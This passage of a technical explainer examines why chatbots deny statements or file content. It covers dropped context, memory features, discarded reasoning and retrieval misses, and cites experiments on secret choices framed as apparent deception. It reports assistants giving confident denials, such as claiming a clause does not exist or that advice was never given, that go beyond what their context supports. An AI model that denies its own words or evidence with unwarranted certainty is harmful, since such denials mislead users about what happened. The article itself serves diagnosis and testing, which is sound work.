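| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Even the 2026 version fell short on about one in six of the factual tests. The rate could well be higher for disputed statements, because the tests covered facts about users, while these disputes are about what the assistant said. An assistant can also use a fact correctly without having its original wording.

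Anthropic lists tasks that need "precise recall of early conversation details" as a poor fit for the version of compaction that runs in the developer's program. Developers can measure how much detail is lost in their own product by placing twenty exact figures in a conversation, letting Claude summarize it, and counting how many figures remain in the summary.

### What memory features store

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
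|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A list of saved memories, or a broader summary updated from many chats | Topics that Claude saves as the user chats, with separate memory for each project | Information the user enters or asks it to save |
| What it can add to a new chat | Memories and details from past chats that seem relevant | Saved memory and, on paid plans, results from searching past chats | Saved information and details from past chats |
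| What the user can inspect | The saved list or an incomplete summary, and sometimes Sources under a reply | Every saved topic, with searches shown as tool calls | Saved information, and sometimes a label under a reply |

ChatGPT's newer memory changes without the user editing it. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The entry a user reads after a dispute may therefore differ from the one the model received. OpenAI also says the memory summary can leave out details ChatGPT still uses, so a missing entry doesn't prove the model lacked the information. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user who had relied on explicit entries as settings called the change "really disruptive". Users can switch back to the older list where that option is available.

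Claude's memory is easier to check. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that everything Claude remembers appears under Topics in the memory settings. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, so if the disputed statement was about a medicine, its absence from the list is expected.

Gemini's use of past chats was on by default when Google announced it in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users outside Europe were getting it too. The label "Your saved info" usually appears when a reply uses saved information, though it sometimes appears by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

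### "You told me this yesterday"

If yesterday's conversation was in a different chat, its messages aren't part of today's context unless a memory feature brings them in. These features are much better suited to storing facts about the user than the assistant's advice. In a new chat, the assistant could ask the painter about the newly plastered bathroom and then say, "I didn't tell you to skip the primer." It seems to remember yesterday's conversation, but its memory may include only the bathroom and not the advice about primer.

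OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail from past chats. It also doesn't search the history for every reply, so having the feature on doesn't show that ChatGPT used it for a particular reply.

Where yesterday's chat took place can rule memory out, or nearly so:

- ChatGPT doesn't create memories from temporary chats, and new messages in a locked chat don't personalize regular chats.
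- Chats outside a ChatGPT project with project-only memory can't draw on chats inside it.
- Claude doesn't save incognito chats to memory or include them when it searches.
- Claude's search covers either chats outside projects or chats within one project, so it doesn't cross that boundary.

Some Claude users on Enterprise plans have an older memory system that updates every 24 hours, so a statement from yesterday afternoon might not have reached it by this morning. The newer system saves as the user chats, so the next conversation can already have the information.

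If the earlier chat was available, the next step is to look for signs that the application used it. Willison found that Claude searched past chats with two tools, `conversation_search` and `recent_chats`, and that their use was visible in the conversation. If today's chat shows no search, the original words probably weren't in the context. If a search returned the primer advice and Claude still denied giving it, the denial contradicted words in its context.

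ChatGPT's Sources list can include a past chat, but the list may be incomplete. When Gemini doesn't explain its sources, Google recommends asking it whether the reply used past chats. Gemini's answer is weaker evidence than a visible search.

### What the account holder can recover

| Record | Available to the account holder | Hidden or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction in the Claude app | The notice on the screen | The summary, which Anthropic doesn't say users can read or export |
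| ChatGPT saved memories | Current entries and, on some plans and platforms, earlier versions | Logs of deleted entries, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT's newer memory | The summary, and any Sources under a reply | Details that the summary omits, and the exact text added to a reply |
| Claude memory | Current topics, in the settings and the export | The wording on the day of the denial, if the topic has changed since |
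| Claude's search of past chats | The tool call, and links to the chats it cites | Other memory that may have reached the same reply |
| Gemini memory | Saved information and the user's prompts in the activity record | The exact text that Gemini added from past chats |

The account holder should copy the memory page before correcting anything on it, and should also open the Sources under the chatbot's denial. OpenAI leaves memory Sources out of shared links, so someone who has only the link can't see them.

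Developers can save Claude's compaction summaries, but they can't tell from OpenAI's encrypted items what the summary contained. By default, OpenAI keeps individual API responses for 30 days, so a developer who hasn't saved the conversation should download it within that time.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory based on it, and the same is true of Claude's newer memory. A surviving entry may be the only sign that yesterday's conversation covered the bathroom, but it's poor evidence of what the assistant said about primer. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their memories, so the organization can't use its audit log to check whether someone changed the entry after the argument.

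## Reasoning that is not carried into the next turn

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for some of them that text is dropped from the context once the reply is complete. Truncation and compaction mostly affect long chats, but a reasoning trace can be gone by the second turn.

Suppose the painter's app had shown a short summary of the model's reasoning above the advice in turn 2: "Considering whether bare plaster needs a thinned first coat. Keeping the answer simple." In the reply itself, the assistant said only that new plaster needs no primer. After the paint peels, the painter quotes the line about the thinned coat and asks why the assistant left that out. The assistant replies that it never considered a thinned coat.

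If the application sent only the messages, the model received the advice without the reasoning behind it. Its "never" was then a guess, as with the missing turn, because nothing in its context showed whether a thinned coat had come up. To the painter this looks worse than an ordinary denial, because the assistant seems to have hidden a thought and then lied about it.

In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the 2025 model o4-mini generated 148 tokens when asked for a joke. Of these, 128 were reasoning, and only the other 20, the joke itself, would be carried into the next turn.

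### The summary isn't the reasoning

The reasoning that a user can read is usually a summary, which a different model from the one that answered the question may have written. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers from November 2026, a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and the model that did the thinking never receives the summary. No API setting returns the full text. ChatGPT also uses a separate summarizer model, which blocks harmful content, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

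The sentence the painter quoted may therefore never have been in the model's context, even if the application kept all the earlier reasoning. This is easy to miss because summaries often use the first person. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the sample summary for a question about the capital of France begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question".

A quotation from a summary of the model's reasoning is secondhand evidence of what the model wrote, so the model may be right to deny the exact wording. If it denies the substance, the investigator needs to know whether the reasoning was still in its context. An export doesn't show this, even if it includes the reasoning.

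The same caution applies to the progress updates that some Claude models write between tool uses, such as a note on what they just found. The developer's program receives a summary of the note. If the program sends the note back, Claude receives the full version.

A chatbot may have reasoned even when the display shows no reasoning. For its newer models, Anthropic's API by default returns thinking blocks with no readable text, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the program can send back. When Claude skips thinking, as it can for a simple request, the API returns no thinking block, so developers can tell hidden reasoning from none. With OpenAI's API, they can tell by checking the count of reasoning tokens.

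### Which models keep earlier reasoning

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | Removed, even if the program sends it back | 2025 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Removed | June 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | Kept | July 2026 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Developers should remove it after the final answer | Undated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models | Kept | November 2026 |
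| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku up to 4.5 | Removed | November 2026 |

OpenAI changed how its models handle reasoning from earlier turns in mid-2026. In June, its guide to reasoning models still said that input and output carry over from step to step but reasoning tokens don't. GPT-5.6 was released with "persisted reasoning" on July 9, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI's *Model guidance* says that GPT-5.6 uses the available reasoning from all turns unless the developer chooses otherwise, while earlier models default to reasoning from the current turn. An investigator who relied on the June guide could wrongly excuse a denial by GPT-5.6, believing that the reasoning was gone.

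OpenAI had told developers that o3 and o4-mini gave their best output without reasoning from earlier turns. It trained GPT-5.6 with reasoning that persists across turns, which it says improves answers over several turns and makes caching more efficient. OpenAI also lists persisted reasoning as a feature of GPT-6 Astra. The `reasoning.context` field in each response shows the setting in effect, so developers don't have to infer it from the model's name.

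It's less clear which older OpenAI models offer the option. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has a one-line note listing it as available only on GPT-5.6 and newer. But a developer tested the setting and reported in the forum post *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted it and GPT-5.2 rejected it. The test is better evidence than OpenRouter's note, though it doesn't show that the earlier reasoning then reaches GPT-5.4.

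All these rules apply only to reasoning from earlier turns. While a model is working on a reply, its reasoning normally stays available between tool calls. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks up three web pages before answering, it can use its reasoning about the first page when it reads the third. The API removes that reasoning only after the user sends another message.

Even where a model keeps earlier reasoning by default, there are several ways for it to go missing:

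- **The program didn't send it.** A developer who manages the conversation history has to return the reasoning items along with the messages. A program that saves only the visible text loses the reasoning, even with GPT-5.6.
- **The developer turned retention off.** OpenAI's setting can limit reasoning to the current turn, and Anthropic lets developers clear old thinking.
- **The conversation moved to another model.** Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the thinking of Claude Fable 5.1, so the API drops it when a user switches from Fable to Opus. In the other direction, on Anthropic's own API, the reasoning survives.

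Some Claude models also tie reasoning to the conversation and account that produced it, which complicates attempts to replay a chat.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. They label their reasoning, tool calls and final answers as separate channels. OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is waiting for a tool's result. Developers can ignore this, so two apps built on the same gpt-oss model can differ in what they keep. Someone who runs gpt-oss can print the exact input for a disputed reply and see whether the reasoning is there.

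### Thinking of a number

The effect is easiest to see in a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 100 and keep it secret. The chatbot replies "Done." Two turns later the user asks for the number, and the chatbot answers 37.

If the model wrote no reasoning before "Done", or its reasoning didn't mention a number, it picked 37 only when the user asked. If the model did choose a number in its reasoning but the application then dropped that reasoning, 37 is still a new choice, because the model no longer had access to the old one. The model can report its earlier choice only if the reasoning stayed in the context.

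Now suppose the app had displayed a summary that read "Settling on 62." The user objects that the number was 62, and the chatbot insists that it was 37 all along. If the summary was accurate, the chatbot's reply is false. But if the reasoning was dropped from the context, the only mention of 62 there is the user's own claim. If the reasoning was kept, the chatbot has contradicted text that the model received, and the investigator has reason to ask why.

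Questions before the reveal make the problem worse. Suppose the chatbot's answers so far are consistent with both 62 and 37, and the user asks whether the number is even. If the dropped number was 62, the right answer is yes, and if it was 37, the right answer is no. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of answering yes must also be the same:

P(yes | visible conversation, dropped number 62) = P(yes | visible conversation, dropped number 37)

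The chatbot would be right every time only if the first probability were 1 and the second 0. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that, in general, no chatbot that receives only the visible conversation can guarantee both that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible and that its answers fit one fixed secret. This is true however good the model is. The chatbot has to either put the secret in the conversation, where the user can read it, or store it somewhere private.

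### Experiments with secret choices

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model received ten numbered options and instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model's state was also identical, and no run could contain its own hidden choice. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across the ten options.

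In a second condition, the context stated the secret choice, for example option 8. The models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the option's value instead of its number, both gave the correct value in all 160 cases. Since both models retained a secret almost perfectly when the context contained it, the scattered answers in the first condition weren't caused by a failure to retain one.

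The paper also reports an experiment in which a model picked an option and its pick was added to the conversation. Later answers followed that pick in about 99% of cases. This helps explain why a chatbot can keep insisting on its answer in a dispute like the one over 62. Once it has written "37" in a visible reply, that number is in its context, so repeating it is no evidence that 37 was the original number.

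The results for explanations were similar. A model that had already picked an option gave reasons that fitted its choice, and when the context supplied both a choice and a reason, the model repeated that reason. If the painter asks why the assistant advised against a primer and the original reasoning is no longer in the context, the assistant may produce a new explanation, so a mismatch with the old summary doesn't show that it is hiding its real reason.

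The result also affects earlier research by Luo and colleagues, who asked models about a secret at different points in a guessing game and treated changes in the answers as changes in the models' beliefs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* found similar changes when no secret had been established, and it's hard to see what belief could have changed in that case. When the context did contain a secret, the changes almost disappeared.

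Baldelli and colleagues tested the effect of dropping reasoning more directly, using two sizes each of gpt-oss and Qwen3. In one task, the model hosted Hangman and had to choose a secret word while the other player guessed letters. In the other, it played a patient with a hidden illness, as if for a medical student practicing diagnosis. A simple program played the other side.

After four turns, the researchers split each conversation into copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all of them fitted the conversation so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret, rejected the other four and hadn't already given the secret away. The table shows the share of 50 runs that passed.

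| Model | Hangman, reasoning dropped | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning dropped | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

In Hangman, every model failed almost every time without its earlier reasoning but passed at least four times in five when the reasoning was kept. The illness results are more mixed. Qwen3 32B barely improved, and it tended to name the illness in the visible conversation, which counts as a failure even if its answers are consistent. Keeping the reasoning in context makes a consistent answer possible but doesn't guarantee one.

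The smaller gpt-oss model typically rejected every candidate, including the one it named when asked to reveal the secret. The larger model often did the same with illnesses, but in Hangman it frequently confirmed several different words. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm a line from an old summary could likewise get a false "no" from one model and an unfounded "yes" from another.

Models also choose some words more often than others. When asked to reveal its secret word, the larger gpt-oss model most often chose "planet", and the smaller one most often chose "python". If a summary mentions "planet" and the chatbot later gives the same word, it may have chosen the word independently both times.

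An application can drop the reasoning and still keep the important part by saving it elsewhere. Baldelli and colleagues tested a design that rewrote a short private note after each turn, and it passed between 76% and 100% of the Hangman runs. The private notes in their designs typically took fewer than 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much space. Four existing memory systems did no better than having no memory, passing between 0% and 14% of the runs. They stored facts from the visible conversation, such as the letters guessed, but not the secret word.

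### What the chat apps do

The companies' API rules don't necessarily apply in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An app can keep reasoning that the API would drop by default, or drop reasoning that the API would keep. OpenAI's description of summaries in ChatGPT covers what users see, not what the app sends with the next message. Anthropic's note that claude.ai can drop the oldest content first doesn't mention thinking.

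ChatGPT may not use the same version of a model as developers do. OpenAI offers developers a separate model, `chat-latest`, which follows the newest model available in ChatGPT, but it recommends the GPT-6 family for developers' own products. The rule for a numbered model in the API may therefore not apply to ChatGPT. Unless OpenAI has said whether the app retains reasoning between turns, an investigator should record this as unknown.

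On November 25, 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman in ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). All three said they had a word in mind and then answered a question about whether it contained an A.

Gemini's displayed summaries show what probably went wrong. The first recorded a decision to use "GALAXY". One turn later, the summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE" and described choosing a six-letter word as if for the first time. Gemini then told the player that there was no A, which is true of JUNGLE, but GALAXY has two.

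This is good evidence that the first choice didn't reach the second turn, but not quite the "verifiable proof" that the paper calls it, since a summary isn't the reasoning itself and a model can overlook text in its context. It also comes from one game in one version of one app. The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT and Claude because neither displayed any reasoning. Both replied that no word was written in the conversation, but the researchers had asked them to "please admit" it. The absence of a stored word would be consistent with the API defaults for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which drop earlier reasoning. Newer models have different defaults, so a test from 2025 is weak evidence about a denial in December 2026.

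Users can run a better test themselves in a new chat with memory turned off:

1. Ask the assistant to think of a random six-digit number, keep it secret and reply only "Done". If the app displays a summary that includes the number, write it down.
2. Ask for the number.
3. Regenerate that reply several times, and compare the numbers. Asking again in the same branch doesn't work, because the first answer would then be in the context.
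4. Repeat the whole test in another new chat.

If the number stays the same within each chat but differs between chats, the app almost certainly carried it over. If it is the same everywhere, it may be the number the model usually picks. If it changes each time the user regenerates the reply, the model probably didn't have a number in its context, either because the app dropped it or because the model never chose one. A reasoning summary that names a number suggests the app dropped it.

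## Uploaded files and the passages the model received

A chatbot may also deny something that is plainly in a file the user uploaded. The file's name in the chat shows only that the application accepted the file. The model may have received all of the text, only the beginning, a few passages found by a search, or none of it.

These disputes often mix two denials, one about the file ("The contract has no break clause") and one about the assistant's own words ("I never told you it had one"). A failed search can explain the first but is a poor explanation for the second. If the assistant quoted the clause in an earlier reply, the application normally sends that reply to the model again, whether or not a new search finds the clause.

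### Two ways to give a model a file

The simpler way is to insert the whole text into the context. Developers who use OpenAI's API can do this by attaching a file to a request. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the model receives both the text of a PDF and an image of each page, but only the text of a Word or PowerPoint file. For spreadsheets, the API takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. A chatbot might therefore deny that a customer in row 1,200 exists, even though the developer attached the whole file.

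The other way is retrieval, which means searching the file and giving the model only the passages found. When the model then answers using those passages, developers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works with files too large for the context window, and OpenAI recommends it to developers for large files.

### How a search picks its passages

Retrieval usually works like this:

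1. The application extracts the text from the file.
2. It splits the text into chunks of a fixed length. Neighboring chunks usually overlap, so that a sentence at the end of one also appears in the next.
3. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. When the user asks a question, the application turns the question, or a search phrase based on it, into a vector in the same way.
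5. The search ranks the chunks by how well they match, and the application gives the top few to the model along with the question.

A common measure of the match is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a chunk vector c, it is

(q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI's *Retrieval* gives the example of a search for "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" has no words in common with the question but scores 65% for meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% for shared words and 28% for meaning.

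Searching by meaning is good at paraphrases and less good at exact terms such as clause numbers, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. OpenAI's file search does both. Its published settings for developers are:

| Setting | Default | What a developer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 800 tokens | 100 to 4,096 tokens |
| Overlap between neighboring chunks | 400 tokens | Up to half the chunk size |
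| Results from searching a file store directly | 10 | Up to 50 |
| Chunks given to the model in the older Assistants API | Up to 20, within a budget of 16,000 tokens | A different number of chunks |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* and applies to GPT-4 and o-series models. OpenAI had scheduled the Assistants API to shut down in August 2026. The current tool lets developers limit the number of results, but its guide, OpenAI's *File search*, gives no default. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* still listed the same chunk settings in August. ChatGPT may use other values.

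### A clause ranked 27th

Suppose the owner of a café uploads a 200-page lease to a chatbot that uses these chunk settings and passes on 20 chunks. OpenAI equates 200 pages with roughly 128,000 tokens. A new chunk starts every 400 tokens, so the number of chunks is

(128,000 − 800) / 400 + 1 = 319

Twenty chunks hold at most 16,000 tokens, or one-eighth of the lease, and less if some overlap. Ten chunks would hold at most one-sixteenth.

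Clause 31.4 of this lease reads: "The Tenant may determine this Lease on its fifth anniversary by giving six months' written notice." In leases, "determine" is an old word for "end". The owner asks in everyday language, "Can I get out of this early?"

| Rank | What the chunk covers | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The landlord's right to end the lease over unpaid rent | Yes |
| 2 | What a tenant owes after leaving before the end of the term | Yes |
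| 3 | Ending the lease after a fire | Yes |
| 20 | Returning the keys | Yes |
| 21 | Where to send notices | No |
| 27 | The tenant's right to determine the lease after five years | No |

The assistant replies that the contract has no clause allowing the tenant to leave early. This looks absurd to the owner, who can see the clause on page 143. But the model received several passages about ending leases, including one that describes a penalty for leaving, and none of them mentioned the tenant's right.

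The way a system merges its rankings can push a good match below the cut-off. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each chunk 1/(k + rank) points from each ranking and adds them up. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026), a study of search in legal documents, uses k = 60. Suppose clause 31.4 ranks 18th for meaning but only 140th for keywords, because it doesn't contain "get out" or "early". With k = 60, it gets 1/78 + 1/200, or about 0.018. The chunk about keys ranks 30th on both lists and gets 2/90, or about 0.022, so it ranks higher. OpenAI's tool also uses this method, with weights that developers can adjust, and then reranks the results.

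Like the "never" the painter got, this denial goes beyond what the context supports. Search results usually come with some indication of what they are, so the model could have said that it found no such clause in the passages it searched.

### What the chat apps do with a long file

OpenAI gives the most detail about ChatGPT Enterprise. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, as of June 2026 the app inserts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text and makes the rest available only through search. If the upload is a single long file, the app inserts the beginning. At 640 tokens per page, that is about the first 172 pages of the café's lease. The model would have clause 31.4 on page 143 but would have to search for anything in the last 28 pages, where contracts often put schedules.

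Uploading a second file can reduce how much of the first is inserted. If the uploads together exceed the limit, ChatGPT Enterprise first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. Suppose the owner uploads the lease with a 100-page survey of 64,000 tokens. Each file first gets 27,500 tokens. That leaves 100,500 tokens of the lease and 36,500 of the survey, so the lease gets another 55,000 × 100,500 / 137,000, or about 40,300. ChatGPT therefore inserts about 106 pages of the lease, and clause 31.4 is now probably outside the inserted part. The owner could then get a different answer to the same question about the lease, even though the survey doesn't mention break clauses.

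According to OpenAI, GPT-series models ran one search per prompt, while the o-series reasoning models could run two or three, changing the search phrase based on earlier results. A model that tries "terminate" and then "determine" has a better chance of finding the clause. OpenAI's descriptions predate the GPT-6 models.

For other plans, OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, updated in late November 2026, doesn't say when ChatGPT inserts a file and when it searches it. It allows documents of up to 2 million tokens, five times the largest window that AI Toolbox listed for ChatGPT, so a file of that size can't be in the context all at once. The café's lease wouldn't fit in the 54,000-token window for instant answers on Plus either.

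Claude's projects have a clearer rule. Claude loads all of a project's files until they approach the context window's limit, then switches to searching them. Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026) describes a visual indicator that marks projects in search mode, and users can see Claude using a "project knowledge search tool". In March, Anthropic offered search mode on all plans, but by late November its *What are projects?* listed it for paid plans only. Anthropic has begun moving some users to a new version of projects, which may work differently.

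A paid project containing only the lease should be far below the limit of a million-token context window. If Claude denied that the clause existed in that project and no search indicator appeared, a failed search would be an unlikely explanation.

Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* doesn't specify when Gemini searches a file instead of inserting it. Google says replies may miss details when uploads are too large, and that a million-token window can handle up to 1,500 pages. At that rate, the 32,000 tokens available without a plan can handle about 48 pages, less than a quarter of the lease.

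### How often searches miss

Legal documents are a hard test for retrieval because they repeat the same phrases and depend on cross-references. Singh and colleagues compared standard ways of splitting legal text with their own method, which keeps sections whole where possible, adds the chapter and section name to each chunk, and includes text from the provisions the section refers to. Other researchers had marked the exact characters in the contracts that answer each question.

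| Documents | Questions | What the study measured | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 776 | Share of the relevant characters in the top 8 chunks | 23.6% | 48.2% |
| Indian criminal procedure code | 501 | How often the top 5 results included a relevant section | 55.7% | 80.4% |
| Indian civil procedure code | 501 | How often the top 5 results included a relevant section | 15.8% | 25.9% |

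A search can find part of an answer, so the contract figures don't mean that the baseline failed on three questions out of four. But on civil procedure, even the better method missed the relevant section about three times in four. Most of the improvement on both Indian codes came from how the method split the text, so chunk boundaries can matter more than the ranking formula.

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) asked models to work out amounts from credit card agreements, giving them either the full agreement or eight retrieved chunks of 900 tokens. Accuracy was slightly lower with the chunks. After reading through the errors, the researchers attributed the drop mainly to conditions, exceptions and links between sections that the chunks didn't fully include. Anthropic says that response quality in Claude projects stays the same in search mode. That may be true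 for typical questions, but people tend to argue about details such as an exception in a single clause.

A search can also return the right kind of clause from the wrong contract. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) measured, in a pool of 362 documents, how many of the top chunks came from a document other than the one with the answer. Contracts resemble each other so closely that the search often returned similar wording from another agreement. Someone who keeps twelve leases in one project should name the lease in the question and check which file the assistant cites.

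All of these studies used research systems, and some gave the model fewer chunks than OpenAI's tool can. They show that misses are common enough to take seriously, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini misses a clause.

### Why "does it ever mention X?" is hard

One passage is enough to show that a contract mentions something. Showing that it doesn't takes the whole contract. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state this condition formally. If S(q) is everything the question asks about and S(E) is everything the evidence describes, then "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

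S(q) ⊆ S(E)

In their example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A complete index of the whole conference can justify a "no". The top 20 search results can't, and neither can a complete index of the main track, because the paper could be in another track. The café owner asked about 200 pages, but the model received only 20 chunks, so the right answer was "unknown".

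Min and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. In each pair, the question and listed facts were the same, and only the completeness of the evidence differed. They also built 1,599 examples from conference proceedings and drug labels. Models from three families often answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown", especially when the text only implied that the evidence was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" ones. A handful of retrieved passages can easily be partial with only implicit signs of it, since each passage may look like an ordinary part of the contract.

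Search results can also make a false "no" more convincing. The default minimum score in OpenAI's older tool was zero, so a search for a clause that didn't exist could still return related passages that didn't contain the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested a simple check that counts how many of a question's words appear in a passage. The check separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, when the unanswerable ones were unrelated to the passage. The score fell to 0.573, close to chance, when people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself.

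*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were also bad at identifying what was missing from a document, and did worse when less was missing. Placeholders at the gaps helped substantially. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but applications could still mark gaps by adding a line such as "pages 12 to 87 not shown" between passages.

The café owner can get a more reliable "no" by searching the PDF for "terminate", "determine", "break" and "surrender". An ordinary word search doesn't match synonyms, but it covers every page that has searchable text.

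### Scanned pages, tables and pictures

A search can find only the text that the application extracted. A scanned page is an image, with no searchable text until software recognizes the letters in it. Many contracts mix typed pages with scanned ones, such as a signature page or a schedule with amendments in pen. If the application extracts only the typed text, the chatbot can quote those clauses perfectly but deny that the handwritten amendment exists, which looks suspiciously selective.

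Whether the model receives pictures depends on where the user put the file. As of late November 2026, ChatGPT can analyze both text and images in a PDF attached directly to a chat, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may not include images from files saved to a project or a custom GPT. In June, OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* described retrieval from those saved files as text-only. The date of the disputed chat matters because the rules for attachments have changed too. In June, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* still said that the handling of images depended on the user's plan and the type of file.

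According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyzes text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. If the café's 200-page lease had a floor plan on page 12, Claude wouldn't analyze the floor plan. Splitting the lease into two 100-page files should fix this. Claude reads only the text in Word files and other non-PDF documents, whatever their length.

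Tables can lose their structure even when all their text is extracted. Extraction may run the cells together without showing which column each belongs to, and a chunk boundary may separate the headings from the rows. A chunk that contains only "3, 48,000, 6" is unlikely to rank well for a question about the rent in year three, and even if the model received it, nothing in the chunk would show which number was the rent. ChatGPT Enterprise usually handles spreadsheets by running Python code on them, and the model then depends on what the code looked up and printed.

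### Testing a denied passage

The tests below work best in a new chat with the same file, model and settings, and with memory off. In the old chat, the assistant's denial is still in the context and could influence the next answer. The order of the tests also matters, because once the user pastes the clause into a chat, the model has it, and later replies in that chat can't show whether the search found it.

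To find the passages in a ChatGPT export, the user can search the tool output on the branch with the denial for a few words of the clause. For a Claude project, the user can look in the export for calls to the search tool and their results. Developers have a better source, but only if they set it up in advance. OpenAI's file search returns the names of cited files but leaves out the passages unless the program requests them with the `file_search_call.results` setting.

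Developers should also check that the search returned something. By May 2026, users on OpenAI's developer forum had reported that searches for the same prompt sometimes found nothing, and that file stores marked "completed" returned empty results. These reports are unconfirmed, but an empty result is easy to spot in a log.

To check the text in the file, the user opens the PDF, searches for a phrase from the clause, and copies the clause into a plain text editor. Some PDF viewers automatically recognize text in pictures, so the chatbot's software may not have been able to extract words that the user can select.

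The café owner could ask again in the lease's own words, "What does the lease say about the Tenant's right to determine it?" If the question leaves out the details of the answer and the assistant still gives the fifth anniversary and six months' notice, it almost certainly got them from the file.

**Paste the clause and ask the original question.** This comes last.

| Test | Result | What it shows |
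|---|---|---|
| Export | The clause is in a tool result before the denial | The model probably received it, unless the application had since cleared that result |
| Export | Only other passages are there | The search probably missed the clause, unless the application also inserted text that the export doesn't record |
| Export | No passages are there | Nothing either way |
| Text in the file | The user can't find or select the clause | The model probably had no text of it, though it may have had an image of the page |
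| Text in the file | The copied text is jumbled | The application may have searched jumbled text |
| Text in the file | The copied text is clean | Extraction probably worked, so ranking or length is a likelier cause |
| Document's words | The assistant gives the correct details | The application can reach the clause, and the first search may well have missed it |
| Document's words | The assistant denies the clause again | The clause may be unextracted, ranked too low or overlooked |
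| Pasted clause | The assistant accepts that the tenant can leave early | The model can interpret the clause when it has it, which fits a missed search but doesn't prove one |
| Pasted clause | The assistant still says the tenant can't leave early | Missing text can't explain this reply, so the problem is a misreading or a disagreement about meaning |

None of these results fully rules out that the model had the clause the first time and failed to use it. If the user pastes the clause and the assistant says it isn't in the file, that is a separate denial, and it may just mean the search still hasn't found the clause.

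If the results are unclear, the owner can save the five pages around clause 31.4 as a separate PDF and ask the original question about that file in several new chats. The short file is only a few thousand tokens, so even a search that passes on 20 chunks would return nearly all of it. If the assistant consistently finds the clause in the short file and consistently misses it in the full lease, the lease's length is the likely cause.

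## Replaying the conversation through an API

An API lets an investigator choose exactly which messages to send to the chatbot. This allows the same kind of experiment on a disputed conversation as the café owner's test with a five-page file, which works by changing what the chatbot receives and comparing the answers. The investigator can send one set of requests with the disputed statement and another without it.

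Replaying the conversation repeatedly, with and without the disputed statement, shows how often the model denies the statement in each case. Comparing the two rates shows how strongly the original denial suggests that the statement was missing, though a replay doesn't recover the original context.

### The procedure

1. Rebuild the branch from the root down to the user's message just before the denial, using the `parent` fields in the export. Leave out the denial and everything after it.
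2. Keep any custom instructions and tool output that the export recorded on that branch.
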